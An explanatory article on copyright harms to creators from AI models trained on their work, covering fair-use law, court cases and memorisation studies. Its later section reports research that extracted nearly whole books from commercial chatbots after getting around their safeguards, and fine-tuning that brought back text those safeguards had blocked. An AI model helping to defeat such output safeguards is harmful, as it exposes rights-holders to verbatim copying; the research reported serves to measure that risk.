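# Harms to Creators from AI Models Trained on Their Own Work: Substitution, Impersonation and Targeting

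## How creative work becomes training data, and what can follow for its owner

Generative AI models, the software behind chatbots and image generators, produce new text, pictures, sound and code on request. Developers train them by running a program over very large collections of existing work until it captures the patterns in them. Much of that work is under copyright, which gives its owner the exclusive right to decide who may copy, adapt or distribute it, and developers often did not ask the owners for permission. Bruni's *Training on Trial* put the number of active US copyright suits over generative AI at nearly one hundred in the spring of 2026. Most challenge the copying done for training, and several also challenge what the finished models produce. Developers rely mainly on fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission.

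People can also use a trained model to write books that compete with those in its training data, imitate a living author, pass off a fake as that author's work, or harass the author. Courts, creators and developers disagree about whether any of these uses should affect the legality or ethics of the original copying.

### One novel's path

Andrea Bartz's thriller *The Herd* is a useful example for tracing how a book becomes training data. Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a fair use ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge William Alsup described the company's handling of their books in unusual detail. Anthropic resisted putting on record exactly which books went into which model, so *The Herd* stands in here for all four of Bartz's novels. Alsup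 did find that at least one work by each author was present at every stage up to the finished model.

A developer first has to obtain a copy of the work. In June 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Its library ended up with five copies of *The Herd* from these two sources. In 2024 Anthropic switched to buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. These books also included *The Herd*. Either way, the company gets a complete digital copy and the author may be paid nothing, since second-hand sales earn no royalty.

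Many other developers download whatever is publicly available on the web. Publishers suing Google allege that it trained its Gemini models on books they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar. No court had ruled on the claim when Southern reported it in July 2026 in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*. Ingram, a book distributor, has offered not to sell a publisher's titles to AI companies if the publisher fills out a form, but it concedes that it cannot always tell who the buyer is (Publishers Weekly, *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies*, 2026).

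Next the developer turns its library into a dataset. Anthropic's engineers chose the books they thought best for training, and they valued well-edited prose like Bartz's. They made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers, then a "tokenized" copy, in which numbers stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each is another full copy of the novel. Anthropic told the court that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made. The U.S. Copyright Office, in its report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), concluded that these steps clearly involve the owner's exclusive right of reproduction. They infringe that right unless the developer has a licence or a defence such as fair use.

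Training adjusts a model's weights, billions of numbers initially set at random, through repeated predictions and corrections. The software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. The Copyright Office gives the example of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" more likely after "there are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket sentence that begins the same way but continues with "sights" shifts the same weights in another direction. After trillions of these corrections, the weights reflect how English sentences are put together, which facts go together and how thrillers withhold what readers want to know.

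This is why people usually can't open a model and read *The Herd* out of it. The book's contribution is spread across a great many tiny shifts in the weights, overlaid by the shifts from millions of other texts. The weights also don't have room for all the training data. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out to the Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set holds some 80,000 gigabytes of images, about 20,000 times as much.

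The argument from size holds for the collection as a whole, but it cannot rule out that the model has kept a particular passage. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that the patterns a model learns may be very general or very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the text itself. Learning such a pattern is called memorisation. So the developer makes temporary copies of the novel while feeding it through in batches, but makes a lasting copy in the weights only where the model has memorised it. Alsup assumed, in the authors' favour, that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, and he still held that the training was fair use.

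Some models then go through fine-tuning, in which the original developer or someone else trains them further on a smaller, chosen set of works. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further into models of their own, and users downloaded one version more than six million times in a single month. Bartz did not allege that anyone had fine-tuned a model on her novels. Someone who wanted a model to write thrillers like hers could do it, but would have to make new copies of the novels first. In the Copyright Office's view, copying the published weights infringes only if they retain substantial protected expression from the book.

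Then a user types a request, which starts the only part of the chain that most users see directly (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*). The model scores the possible next tokens, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the cycle repeats until there is a paragraph or a chapter. The model does not look anything up in Anthropic's library during this process, and the output ordinarily contains no copy of *The Herd*. There are two exceptions. The model may reproduce a memorised passage, or the system may respond to the request by searching the web or a database and giving the model what it finds. The second technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes a new copy whether or not the text was ever in the training data. Anthropic placed filters between model and user, and the authors who sued it did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing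 passage. A person who runs a downloaded model can leave such filters out.

The user may then read the chapter and forget it, sell it, or sell it with Bartz's name on the cover, and the developer often does not know which. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the news organisations suing it. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, objected in *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* that a log shows the prompt and the reply but almost never whether the user published the reply, sold it or read it instead of subscribing. The objection is right about resale. It is less convincing where the user asked for the news article itself, since the reply may then substitute for it, but even there the log cannot show whether the user would have paid.

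The copying therefore happens at the start of the process, and the injury comes at the end. Anthropic copied *The Herd* when it downloaded, scanned, cleaned and tokenised the book, but no reader saw those copies. Apart from the sale that each pirated file displaced, they cost Bartz nothing by themselves. The rival thriller that a stranger later sells may not contain a single sentence from *The Herd*.

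### Creator and rights-holder

Bartz wrote *The Herd*, and she and a company she set up to market her books own the copyright, so she is both its creator and a rights-holder. Many creators are not rights-holders. Academic publishers and news organisations often require writers to assign them the whole copyright, and can then license the work against the writers' wishes.

Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, sold Microsoft access to its authors' research in 2024, in a deal worth almost £8 million in its first year. The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research* reported complaints from academics that they had not been told, could not opt out and would get no extra payment. The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, argued in *AG Demands Prior Consent for AI Use of Academic and News Content* that training goes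 far beyond what anyone intended when drafting publishing contracts, and that some publishers may have licensed rights they never held. An author whose publisher did not hold the rights it licensed may have a claim. But an author who assigned all rights to the publisher can't sue for infringement over training the publisher agreed to, so the objection that nobody intended this use is then a complaint about fairness.

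Publishers can let authors choose whether their books are licensed for AI training. HarperCollins asked its authors to opt in to a three-year licence for selected non-fiction titles, with $2,500 a book for the author and the same for the publisher, The Bookseller reported in *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles*.

After a model is trained on a work, the copyright owner and the creator can suffer different harms. The copyright owner bears any lost sales, and the creator shares the loss only as far as a contract passes it along. A fake article under a scholar's name harms the scholar, even if the publisher licensed the training and was paid for it.

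### The harms, the legal test and the question

Downstream use of a model, meaning anything anyone does with it after training, may cause five kinds of harm to a creator or rights-holder.

Direct substitution is the loss of sales because an output repeats the work, or because a product built from it does the same job. In *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement*, Albanese (2026) reported that textbook authors who sued OpenAI in August 2026 argue that schools may replace textbooks altogether with products that run on language models. Market dilution is the loss of sales or visibility to a mass of AI-made competitors, which need not resemble any one work. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of thousands of machine-written romance novels that leave fewer buyers for human-written ones. Style imitation is new work made to read, look or sound like one creator's, such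 as a thriller with its own plot and characters that a fan of Bartz would take for hers.

Impersonation and targeting harm the person more than the work. Impersonation is the use of a creator's name, voice or likeness without consent, as when a seller puts a real novelist's name on a machine-written book or clones a singer's voice for a song the singer never recorded. Targeting is the use of a model to harass, discredit or attack someone whose work was in its training data. For example, a user might generate a racist essay in a journalist's style and circulate it as a leaked draft.

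United States law tests the developer's copying under section 107 of the Copyright Act, title 17 of the United States Code. It gives judges four factors to weigh together, with no fixed formula, and the burden of proof is on the party that did the copying:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
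3. How much of the work the copyist took, and how important that part was to the whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Only the fourth fair use factor concerns the use's effect on the work's market or value, and its text does not specify how far along the chain from copying to harm a judge should look. This leaves open whether harm at the last step, often caused by a third party, can count against the developer's copying at the first.

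The argument for counting competition from AI-written books is that copyright law may otherwise never take account of it. A rival thriller that copies nothing doesn't infringe, so the ruling on the training copies may be the only point at which a judge can consider the rivalry. The arguments against are that the harm had not happened when the developer made the copies, that other people may be the ones who cause it, and that a model trained without *The Herd* would probably write thrillers just as well. Two judges of the same California court disagreed about this in the same week of June 2025. Judge Alsup thought competition from AI-written books was no more a concern of copyright than competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well. Judge Vince Chhabria, in a suit by authors against Meta, thought a flood of such books might defeat fair use if the authors could prove it.

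## Which harms the fair-use test counts

The wording of the fourth fair-use factor could cover almost any loss, but courts read it more narrowly. A critic who quotes a novel to mock it may owe the novelist nothing, even if the criticism ruins the book's sales. But a magazine that prints the best pages before publication may owe damages for a few hundred words. Lawyers call a loss that counts under the test a cognizable harm, and much of the dispute over AI training is about which losses qualify.

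### How courts separate one loss from another

In 1979 the political magazine *The Nation* obtained a stolen manuscript of former President Gerald Ford's memoirs and ran an article built around roughly 300 words quoted from it. The publisher had already sold *Time* the right to print the first excerpts. *Time* cancelled the excerpts and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court called market effect the most important of the four fair-use factors and found that *The Nation* had competed directly for the market in pre-publication excerpts.

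*The Nation* argued, and the appeals court agreed, that *Time* might have pulled out because the article revealed Ford's facts, which anyone may report, and not because it copied his sentences. AI developers now make a similar argument, that a model trained without a particular book would write just as well. The U.S. Supreme Court said that once a copyright owner shows a reasonably probable link between the infringement and the lost revenue, the infringer has to prove that the loss would have happened anyway. The justices were discussing damages, so the rule doesn't carry over directly to fair use. But it suggests that if Bartz could first show a probable link between the copying and lost revenue, the developer should have to prove that a model trained without *The Herd* would write thrillers just as well.

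Under the same ruling, an owner need only show that the potential market would suffer if the use "should become widespread". A general freedom to print pre-publication excerpts could end the trade in them, even though one article could hardly do so. In a training case, a judge therefore considers the loss if every developer copied novels without paying, which is much larger than the price of one copy of *The Herd*.

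In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parody may kill demand for the original, as a scathing theatre review may, without doing any harm that copyright recognises. The case concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", whose publisher had sued. The harm that counts is demand lost because the copy offers buyers a substitute, so a judge has to find out how sales were lost as well as how many. Nor could the publisher complain of losing the market for licensed parodies, because an owner's potential markets include only those that creators would in general enter or license others to enter, and few creators license mockery of their own work.

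The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back instead of ruling outright for 2 Live Crew. The song was rap as well as parody, and the publisher might well have licensed a non-parody rap version, but neither side had offered evidence about that market. The Court counted the missing evidence against 2 Live Crew, which bore the burden of proof. It also softened the ranking from the Ford case, saying that the importance of market harm varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors.

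A machine-written thriller makes no comment on Bartz's *The Herd*, so the exemption for parody does not cover it. A reader may choose it instead of buying Bartz's book, which looks like usurped demand. But 2 Live Crew's record contained Orbison's music, and the thriller may contain nothing from Bartz's book. Justice Anthony Kennedy remarked in a separate opinion in *Campbell* that creative works can compete with one another for the same market, and developers can fairly quote him. The majority did not have to decide whether a new work that copies nothing can usurp demand.

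The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dealt with a technology closer to AI in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of library books in full to let people search them and see "snippets" a few lines long. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, the court accepted that there would be some loss of sales but thought the snippets too disjointed to replace a book. Even a determined searcher could piece together no more than 16 per cent of one. The judges also gave a reason that would apply to larger losses. If a student learns from a snippet that Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in 1921 and so doesn't buy the biography, the biographer loses a sale, but copyright in the biography does not cover that fact.

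The authors in that case argued that hackers might steal the scans and that the libraries that received digital copies from Google might misuse them. The court accepted the hacking argument in theory, because a copyist who unreasonably exposed the copyright owner to the risk of a public supply of substitutes might lose the fair-use defence, even without intending it. This argument failed on the evidence, since Google guarded the scans well and nobody had stolen any. The court called the risk from libraries sheer speculation, and added that a library that infringed would itself be liable.

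A stranger's later conduct can count against the original copying, at least where the copyist carelessly makes that conduct possible. In the Google case, the danger was that the scans themselves would leak. A model that outputs memorised chapters on request presents much the same danger. The ruling gives Bartz less help when a stranger uses a model to write a new thriller, because that doesn't release the original text.

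### One use or two

Both sides in the AI cases cite the Supreme Court's most recent fair use decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), on how to divide a chain of copying into separate uses. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, as a reference for an artist. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of pictures from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 as a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The Court sided with her on the first fair use factor, the only one before it.

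The U.S. Supreme Court's majority identified several uses of Goldsmith's photograph of Prince: Warhol's making of the series, *Vanity Fair*'s publication of one picture in 1984, and the foundation's licensing of *Orange Prince* in 2016. Goldsmith had dropped her claims over everything except the 2016 licence and similar commercial licensing, so the Court judged only the licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the pictures. It explained that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. A portrait of Prince in a magazine about Prince serves the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph. If *Orange Prince* had appeared in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol, the Court's conclusion might have been different.

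The majority also tied the first factor to the fourth. The more a use differs in purpose from the original, the less likely it is to take the original's customers, though the link is not absolute. Bruni argues that the link is much weaker for AI training, because a model can have a very different purpose from a novel and still compete with novels. If the two factors favor different sides, the result may depend on whether outputs count under the fourth.

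On one view, training and output are a single use. A developer copies novels to build a product that writes, so whatever the product does to novelists' sales is an effect of the copying. The best argument for this view is consistency. Developers argue that training is transformative because the finished model can produce new text. If the outputs help the developer under the first factor, it is hard to see why they should be ignored under the fourth. The Google Books court took a similar approach. It judged the scanning by what the search tool showed the public, and said that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had opened the full scans to readers. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned this way about Meta's Llama models in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He described a product able to do severe damage to the market for the works Meta had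 copied, and he gave that damage more weight than the purpose of the copying. The Third Circuit also gave weight to what the product was for in its September 2026 ruling against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on a competing service's case summaries.

The opposing view treats the training copies and each output as separate uses. An output that reproduces protected text can infringe, and the owner can sue over it. Other outputs are lawful, and no author has a right to prevent them. If losses from lawful outputs could defeat the fair-use defence for training, a dispute about copies would give Bartz control over plots, genres and ways of writing, which copyright deliberately withholds from her. A developer could also hardly know when training a model whether it was acting lawfully, because the answer would depend on everything users later did with the model.

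The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind both California judges, gave this view some support in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade had copied Sega's game programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, then sold games that competed with Sega's. The court held that the copying was fair and did not treat the new competition as a reason to forbid it. The Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, argued in an October 2026 brief in the litigation against OpenAI that such precedents are distinguishable. There is good reason to say so, because Accolade wanted the console's technical requirements, which copyright doesn't protect, while Anthropic's engineers wanted well-edited prose, whose quality is the author's own contribution.

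Analysing each use separately does not always favour the developer. According to *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*, a note by the law firm White & Case, Judge Alsup applied every factor to three of Anthropic's activities: training the models, scanning purchased books, and downloading pirated ones. He held that the first two were fair but refused to excuse the pirated library. Judge Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they served, and Bruni observes that their unlawful source did not decide the case for him. Anthropic would have done better on the pirated books if Alsup had treated downloading and training as one use.

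Defenders of AI developers read *Warhol* as requiring courts to examine each use separately. On that reading, training can be fair because it creates a new technology, even if an output that repeats a book is not. The Copyright Alliance argues from the same decision that training is not transformative, and that *Warhol* undermines the older cases developers rely on. It could argue that the majority looked past the new expression in Andy Warhol's picture to the picture's commercial purpose, and that a model supplying readers with fiction serves the same purpose as the novels it was trained on.

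*Warhol* does not fully support either side. Goldsmith had sued over a commercial sale, the last in a series of uses, so the justices did not have to decide whether harm from a later use can count against an earlier one. Authors who sue over training are challenging the first use. Under the use-by-use approach, a judge examines that copying, but the approach leaves open which of its consequences matter. Secretly copying a house key and later using it to burgle the house are separate acts, but the burglary is still an effect of the copying. The view that separates training from output therefore also has to assume that lawful competition is not a cognizable harm, however it came about. Judge Alsup accepted that premise and Judge Chhabria did not, which is why they disagreed about market dilution.

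### The licence fee the developer did not pay

A lost licence fee is a harm caused by the copying itself. If a developer would otherwise have paid to train on *The Herd*, Bartz loses that fee as soon as the developer copies the book, even if nobody ever uses the model. Her loss doesn't depend on what users do, so she doesn't need records of what they typed. This makes the fee attractive to plaintiffs, who can claim it without first settling whether training and output are one use.

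The leading precedent is *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* (1994), in which the American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers of scientific journals sued Texaco, an oil company whose 400 to 500 researchers photocopied articles for their own files. The Second Circuit held that this was not fair use. The evidence of lost subscriptions was weak, and the court relied heavily on the fees the publishers could have collected through the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold photocopying licences on their behalf.

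Critics call this kind of reasoning circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for permission, so the owner can always claim the missing fee as a loss. But the owner has a right to the fee only if the use is unfair, which is what the court is deciding. If the missing fee always counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. The Second Circuit recognised this problem and counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, thought the reasoning was still circular. He argued that a real market in photocopying licences would form only if courts rejected fair use, so the majority could not use that market as a ground for rejecting it.

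Some limit of this kind is necessary, because owners would charge for a great many uses if they could. Authors Alliance gives the examples of a small payment for every quotation in an academic paper and a fraction of a penny for every thumbnail picture in a search result. It also cites *Blanch v. Koons*, in which the Second Circuit gave no weight to a photographer's supposed market for the use of her pictures in art, since she had never licensed one for that purpose. Nor does a market for one kind of use prove a market for another. The authors who sued Google pointed to existing schemes that paid for digital access to books, but the court answered that those schemes let people read substantial portions, which Google's snippets did not.

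Anthropic and Meta both won on whether unpaid licence fees for AI training count as a harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria agreed that they do not, although they disagreed about competition from AI-written books. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, quotes Alsup's view that a market for training licences may well develop but "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Perkins Coie's *Court Sides With Meta on Fair Use and DMCA Questions*, another law firm's summary, reports that Chhabria found the argument for counting these fees circular.

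Their agreement may not last. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market in training licences already exists, citing deals between the Associated Press and OpenAI in 2023, the *New York Times* and Amazon in 2025, and Princeton University Press and the licensing company Cashmere in August 2026, along with several in music. There were few such deals to cite when Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in 2021. A judge applying the *Texaco* limit now can consider signed contracts, which Blanch could not offer as evidence.

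The contracts are weaker evidence of an established market than they appear. Companies will pay to avoid a lawsuit they fear losing, so part of the price reflects the unsettled law. Some deals also cover more than permission to train. OpenAI's agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer, which the brief also cites, lets ChatGPT show users summaries of current articles. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, the contracts would not matter at all, because copyright gives authors no claim to this market.

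Bruni warns courts against both inventing speculative markets and dismissing new ones merely because a transformative use needs no licence. In its report on training, the Copyright Office concluded that lost licensing should weigh against fair use where licences are available or likely to be feasible. In a footnote to the Ford case, the U.S. Supreme Court described an economic argument that supports the same conclusion. Under that argument, fair use should apply where the market fails or where the owner would ask a price near zero. A developer can negotiate with HarperCollins for a list of titles, but not with the owners of a billion web pages. If courts adopted this approach, they might count the lost licence fee for *The Herd* and ignore it for a forum post in the same dataset.

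### Losses that no author could have expected

Copyright in the United States exists mainly to give people a reason to create, and two law professors have used that purpose to limit which harms should count. In *Copyright Harm, Foreseeability, and Fair Use* (2007), Christina Bohannan argued that courts deciding fair use should concentrate on harm that could affect the incentive to create or distribute a work, and should use foreseeability to identify it. In *Foreseeability and Copyright Incentives* (2009), Shyamkrishna Balganesh proposed a similar limit on infringement itself. An owner would have to show that a creator could reasonably have anticipated that kind of copying when making the work. On this account, losing an unforeseeable source of income does not weaken the incentive, because that income can't have been a reason to create the work.

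*The Herd* appeared in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Bartz can't have been counting on fees from chatbot developers when she wrote it, and few novelists at the time expected to compete with machines. On a strict application, the law should not count the lost training fee as a harm, and probably not a flood of machine-written thrillers either. The same would be true of most of the books in Anthropic's pirated library, and of nearly everything written in the twentieth century.

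Whether a use was foreseeable depends largely on how a judge describes it. No novelist in 2019 foresaw this industry, but any of them could have foreseen a company copying whole books, without paying for them, to build a commercial product. Lew Wallace published *Ben-Hur* in 1880, before the film industry existed, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable for putting scenes from it on screen. The justices treated the film as a dramatisation, which a novelist of Wallace's time could have expected. A judge who called it a motion picture and applied a strict foreseeability test might have found for the company.

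The theories also give an odd result over time. A novelist who starts a book in 2026 knows that developers may train on it, so the loss that did not count for *The Herd* might count for Bartz's next novel. But whether she can expect a fee depends on whether courts require one, so the reasoning is circular again. Judge Chhabria is also concerned with the incentives of people who have yet to write. What authors expected in 2019 has little bearing on whether the market in 2030 will be large enough to make a thriller worth writing. Foreseeability is a more persuasive reason to disregard lost licence fees for old books than to disregard competition that discourages new ones.

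### The treaty test and the European opt-out

The United States has also accepted an international standard, the three-step test in the Berne Convention and the TRIPS agreement on trade and intellectual property. It permits exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel read "normal exploitation" to include ways of earning money that are likely to become important as well as those that already are, which comes close to the limit in *Texaco*. The European Union applies the test too, but it has a specific rule for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this purpose, unless the owner has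 expressly reserved the right, in machine-readable form for works online. An owner who opts out in time can demand a fee, and the claim is not circular because the legislature has already decided who holds the right. Otherwise the owner has no claim over copying within the exception, however many sales are later lost to the model's outputs. Only the rights holder can opt out, so an author who has assigned the rights to a publisher depends on the publisher to do so.

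## Outputs that repeat a work or replace the product it came from

A reader who can get a book's text from a chatbot has less reason to buy the book, and even judges who favour AI developers accept that copyright law treats that loss as a harm. Owners can also lose customers to a product that a developer builds from their work, even if the product never shows any of its text. Researchers have measured how much text a model can repeat, mostly in laboratory tests. The fullest court record of a replacement product concerns a legal search engine that closed in 2021.

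### How memorised text comes out of a model

A model writes one token at a time, so it repeats a passage only if it produces the original's next token at every step. If it gives each correct token a probability of 98 per cent, it will produce 50 correct tokens in a row, a little under 40 words, about 36 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a token, the chance falls to about one in 200, and at 50 per cent to less than one in a thousand trillion. A model that has only learned how thrillers usually go will not write out a page of Bartz's *The Herd* by accident. If a long passage comes out word for word, the weights almost certainly held it already.

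Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that larger models memorise more, and that models reproduce more of a text when the prompt contains a longer passage from it. Developers delete duplicate files before training, but famous paragraphs remain in the thousands of reviews and fan pages that quote them. Popular novels and song lyrics are therefore at more risk than a book few people have discussed online.

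Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how memorisation varies between books. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, they could calculate how likely a model was to continue a passage exactly, without repeatedly generating text and checking for a match. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely and could produce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a very short prompt.

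An early version of the study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time, but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by the less famous Richard Kadrey. Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta, in which Judge Chhabria found that nobody could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. He rejected the argument that the model's outputs replaced the books by repeating them. The low figure for Kadrey's novel is consistent with that finding, and the gap between the two books suggests that authors with very different sales can't easily rely on one another's evidence of memorisation.

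Memorisation probably causes few lost sales, even for Harry Potter, because someone with the skill and hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model can find a pirated copy of the novel much more easily. The memorised text matters more as evidence of what the developer has distributed.

Most people use models through a company's website or app, where the company can put safeguards between the weights and the user. It can train the model to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and it can block answers that match a database of protected text, though a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a passage with a few words changed. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems from 2025 on the first Harry Potter book. They recovered nearly 96 per cent of it from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting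 around its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. They recovered roughly three-quarters from each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without having to get around safeguards. Safeguards can make a large difference, but in 2025 they varied greatly from company to company.

Filtering a model's output does not change its weights, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can bring back text that a company's safeguards had blocked. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning data. They reported recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. Given a summary of part of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World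 and Me*, the ordinary GPT-4o wrote a version in its own words, while the fine-tuned one reproduced substantial excerpts verbatim.

These percentages count a word as recovered if it fell within a long enough run of matching words in any of the model's attempts, excluding phrases that the prompt had supplied. Pooling many attempts makes a high total easier to reach, and a book can score 85 per cent without the model ever producing readable chapters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that the headline claims are incorrect, or at best seriously overstated, because they depend on this measure and on how the experimenters extracted the text. It adds that the study reports too little detail to settle which. The side-by-side passages from Coates don't depend on the score. They are good evidence that a model can refuse to reproduce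 text it still contains, but poor evidence of how much of a typical book a customer could get.

Such findings can still be of some use to authors in court. The authors who sued Google over its scans could not produce evidence that any had leaked. An author whose book a commercial model reproduces has that kind of evidence, although a judge would still have to decide whether the developer's precautions were unreasonable and whether anyone would read the book through the model.

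### Song lyrics

A chatbot can reproduce a whole song's lyrics in one answer, so lyrics are a harder case for developers than novels. In October 2023 Concord, Universal Music's publishing arm and other music publishers sued Anthropic over about 500 songs, alleging that Claude gave users all or most of the words on request. Lyric websites pay publishers for the right to display lyrics, so an answer from Claude can replace a page that earns the publishers money.

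In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the publishers argue that training on lyrics has no new purpose when the product reproduces them, and that Anthropic could have bought licences as lyrics websites do. Anthropic replies that it trained Claude to learn how language works and never wanted it to repeat songs. It says the publishers' side typed many of the requests in evidence to draw out the lyrics. It also argues that counting a lost training fee as market harm is circular. Who is responsible when a user asks for a song is a separate dispute.

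In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. The publishers had not shown harm that money could not compensate for, and she declined to define a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether training needed a licence. Anthropic had already agreed to keep its lyric filters running. She heard argument on fair use on 21 October 2026.

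If the filters work, most of the losses from repeated lyrics are in the past, and damages for the outputs could cover them. Whether those outputs should also count against the training depends on whether a judge treats training and output as one use. The publishers have a better argument for treating them as one use than Bartz has, because she never alleged that Claude had output a passage from her books.

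### A search engine built to replace Westlaw

Westlaw, an online legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries called headnotes to court opinions. Its editors choose which points of law to summarise, keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, and link it to the passage it describes. The opinions are public, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes but not in the judges' words.

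According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), lawyers could type a question in plain language into ROSS Intelligence's search system, and it would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. The system did not write any text of its own. It needed examples to learn which passages answered a question. The ABA Journal reported that Thomson Reuters would not license Westlaw's content to a competitor, so ROSS turned to a company called LegalEase Solutions for training material.

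LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. For a time LegalEase also used a text-scraping bot, according to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023). Thomson Reuters called the questions headnotes with question marks. ROSS admitted that the headnotes had influenced the questions but said lawyers had drafted them.

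Thomson Reuters said that all 25,000 memos were copies. An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions and differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed those headnotes and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

ROSS charged prices similar to Westlaw's and ran advertisements comparing the two. Its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Such evidence of substitution is rare in AI cases. Thomson Reuters could name a product, a market and lost customers, while most authors can only predict that they will lose readers.

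Judge Bibas had largely left the dispute for a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* calls his decision the first by a US court to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. He found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied favoured ROSS. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that he also counted harm to a potential market for training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had trained tools of its own. Four months later, Judges Alsup and Chhabria declined to count harm to that kind of market for books.

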